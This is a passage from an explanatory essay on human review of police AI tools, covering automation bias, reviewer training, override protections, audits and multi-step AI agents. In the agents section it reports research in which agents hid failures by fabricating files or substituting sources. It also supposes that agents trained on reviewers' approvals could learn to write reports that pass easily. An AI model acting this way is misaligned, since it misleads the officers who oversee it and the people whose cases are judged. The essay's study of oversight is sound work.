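**Training with known errors** has the best support. The EDPS wants operators to see cases in which the software was wrong and practise responding to them. It cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias among people who monitor industrial processes, so police forces would still need to test the training on their own reviewers. They should measure how often reviewers override correct outputs, as well as how often they correct wrong ones, in case the training teaches officers to distrust everything.

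Officers who see their results may also discover that they miss more than they thought. Their confidence could fall while their work improves, which would look like a failure in a survey of perceived control.

**More time** should help if officers are currently too rushed to open the file. The EDPS notes that automation bias can get worse under time pressure, but this does not show how much an extra minute would help. The right amount of time also depends on the task, since confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether it shows an offence. Raising the time per case from two minutes to six would take about 670 more hours for every 10,000 cases, so a force should first test the change with planted errors and measure how many more of them officers catch.

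**Protection for officers who override** the software is meant to remove their fear of being wrong after going against it. The EDPS argues that operators can use their judgement only if they do not fear consequences from their employer. A rule could protect any officer who gives a checkable reason for an override, even if the software later turns out to be right. This would probably make officers feel freer, but it would also protect an officer who overrules only the scores he dislikes, as long as he can find such a reason.

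Freedom to overrule the AI may also achieve little if the organisation has the wrong priorities. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness. In a police force that rewards arrests, officers who feel free to overrule a face match may still see little reason to do so.

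Requiring officers to give written reasons only when they disagree with the AI can discourage overrides. Requiring reasons for agreement too would make both choices take the same effort. If a reason takes two minutes to write and officers agree in 9,500 of 10,000 cases, the extra writing would take about 317 hours. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of those cases would reduce that to about 32 hours. Officers would have to commit to a decision before learning whether they needed to explain it. Otherwise, they could avoid the work by changing their answer.

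### A second opinion and a later check

A second review can be blind, as described earlier, or sequential, in which the second reviewer sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. Blind review protects better against copying, but someone must resolve disagreements. It also takes more work, because the second reviewer cannot rely on the first reviewer's notes.

In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, some people abandoned a correct judgement after seeing a wrong rating, which is another reason to hide the software's output from at least one of the two officers. Sharing a decision may also weaken each officer's sense of responsibility, although one participant in the marking study said that sharing it with the AI made her feel safer.

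Audits usually come too late for the person concerned. The EDPS points out that when reviewers check only a sample of decisions, people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. It suggests checking more cases where the stakes are high or the system's confidence is low, while making sure the sample represents different groups. A force would also need to include some routine, high-confidence cases, since software can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

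An audit improves later decisions only if somebody acts on its findings. For example, if auditors find that the software keeps attributing one man's arrests to his brother, the police force can warn its officers or ask the supplier to fix the matching.

The EDPS also recommends making it easy for affected people to report errors and appeal. They may know things that are not in the file, such as that an arrest on a suspect's record was actually his brother's, or that a woman's husband has bought a gun since her interview. Their reports could correct errors that a second officer would miss, but police cannot always tell a suspect about an assessment without damaging an investigation, and someone in shock may be unable to check one.

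### When the software takes many steps

These measures are mostly designed for a reviewer who has one output to check. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents make checking much harder. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of steps, such as searching files, running other programs and writing a report.

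Suppose an officer asks an AI agent to prepare a domestic violence assessment. It searches several databases, combines the records it finds, summarises earlier incidents and recommends a risk level. If it confuses two men with similar names while combining the records, every later step may be logical, but the officer receives a clear summary of the wrong man's history.

If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, about a third of its reports will contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. The officer could approve every step, but 98% of her approvals would be correct even if she read nothing. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who face constant requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention. If she approves only the final report, she has fewer decisions to make but must find a mistake that may have occurred many steps earlier.

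A reviewer may not be able to rely on the agent's account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. An agent's written reasoning can also differ from what led to its actions. A record of the agent's actual database searches is therefore better evidence than its summary of them.

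Frequent use may also erode the skills that reviewers need. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because people get less practice as a system does more but still have to take over when it fails. Officers who have not assessed a case themselves for two years may find it hard to recognise a poor assessment. If developers train agents on users' approvals, an agent could also learn to write reports that tired people approve quickly.

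Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may do without permission, and grouping related steps so a person can review them together. For example, a police agent could search a database on its own but would need approval to add anyone to a watchlist. They also suggest planting errors to test reviewers, having reviewers regularly work without AI, giving them breaks, rotating them, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output.

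The paper argues for a position and does not test these measures together. Much of its evidence on agents comes from programmers, who can often undo a bad change more easily than police can undo an arrest. It acknowledges that users may dislike designs that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. Once officers know that their supervisor checks review times, some will leave a file open without reading it.

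### Would better software do more?

These efforts to improve the reviewer may distract a police force from the software. The EDPS warns that organisations may put off proper testing because they expect people to catch the errors. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to notice, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

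The two teams in the earlier example show how much the software matters. Team A caught 19% of wrong scores, while Team B caught 56%. Team A also made far more of the correct scores wrong. The table shows how many wrong scores would remain out of 10,000 if a better model made half as many errors and the teams' rates stayed the same.

| | No review | Team A reviews | Team B reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
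| Original software, 800 errors | 800 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Better software, 400 errors | 400 | about 690 | about 230 |

If the software made half as many errors and nobody reviewed its scores, as many mistakes would remain as when Team B carefully reviews the original software's scores. Compared with no review, Team A adds even more mistakes when the software is better, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct scores to change wrongly. In practice, Team B might also become less attentive as errors became rarer.

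Still, a better model can't correct for information it never receives. If a clerk files an arrest under the wrong brother's name, the model may produce the wrong score, while an officer who knows the family could spot the problem at once. Police may also have no better model and need to decide tonight whether to protect someone.

Not using a tool has drawbacks too, because the alternative is usually an officer's own judgement. Without VioGén, for example, a woman's protection could depend more on which officer she meets, so the software's errors alone are not enough reason to abandon it.

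The case against deployment is much stronger if the tool's purpose is the problem. The EDPS argues that systems that violate fundamental rights should be prohibited, and gives emotion recognition in recruitment as an example. At the British workshop, the objection to reoffending scores was also about their purpose.

Sometimes a force can refuse to use a tool in the cases where it works badly. For instance, it could block face searches with very blurred pictures, so that no operator has to judge the resulting lookalikes. This would lose some genuine leads but require no extra vigilance.

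Before buying a tool, a force could give the same closed cases to its officers alone, to the software alone and to officers using the software, and compare the errors. If officers using the software do worse than the software alone, the force needs to change the human review or drop it where the law allows. If officers do best by themselves, accuracy is not a reason to buy the tool.
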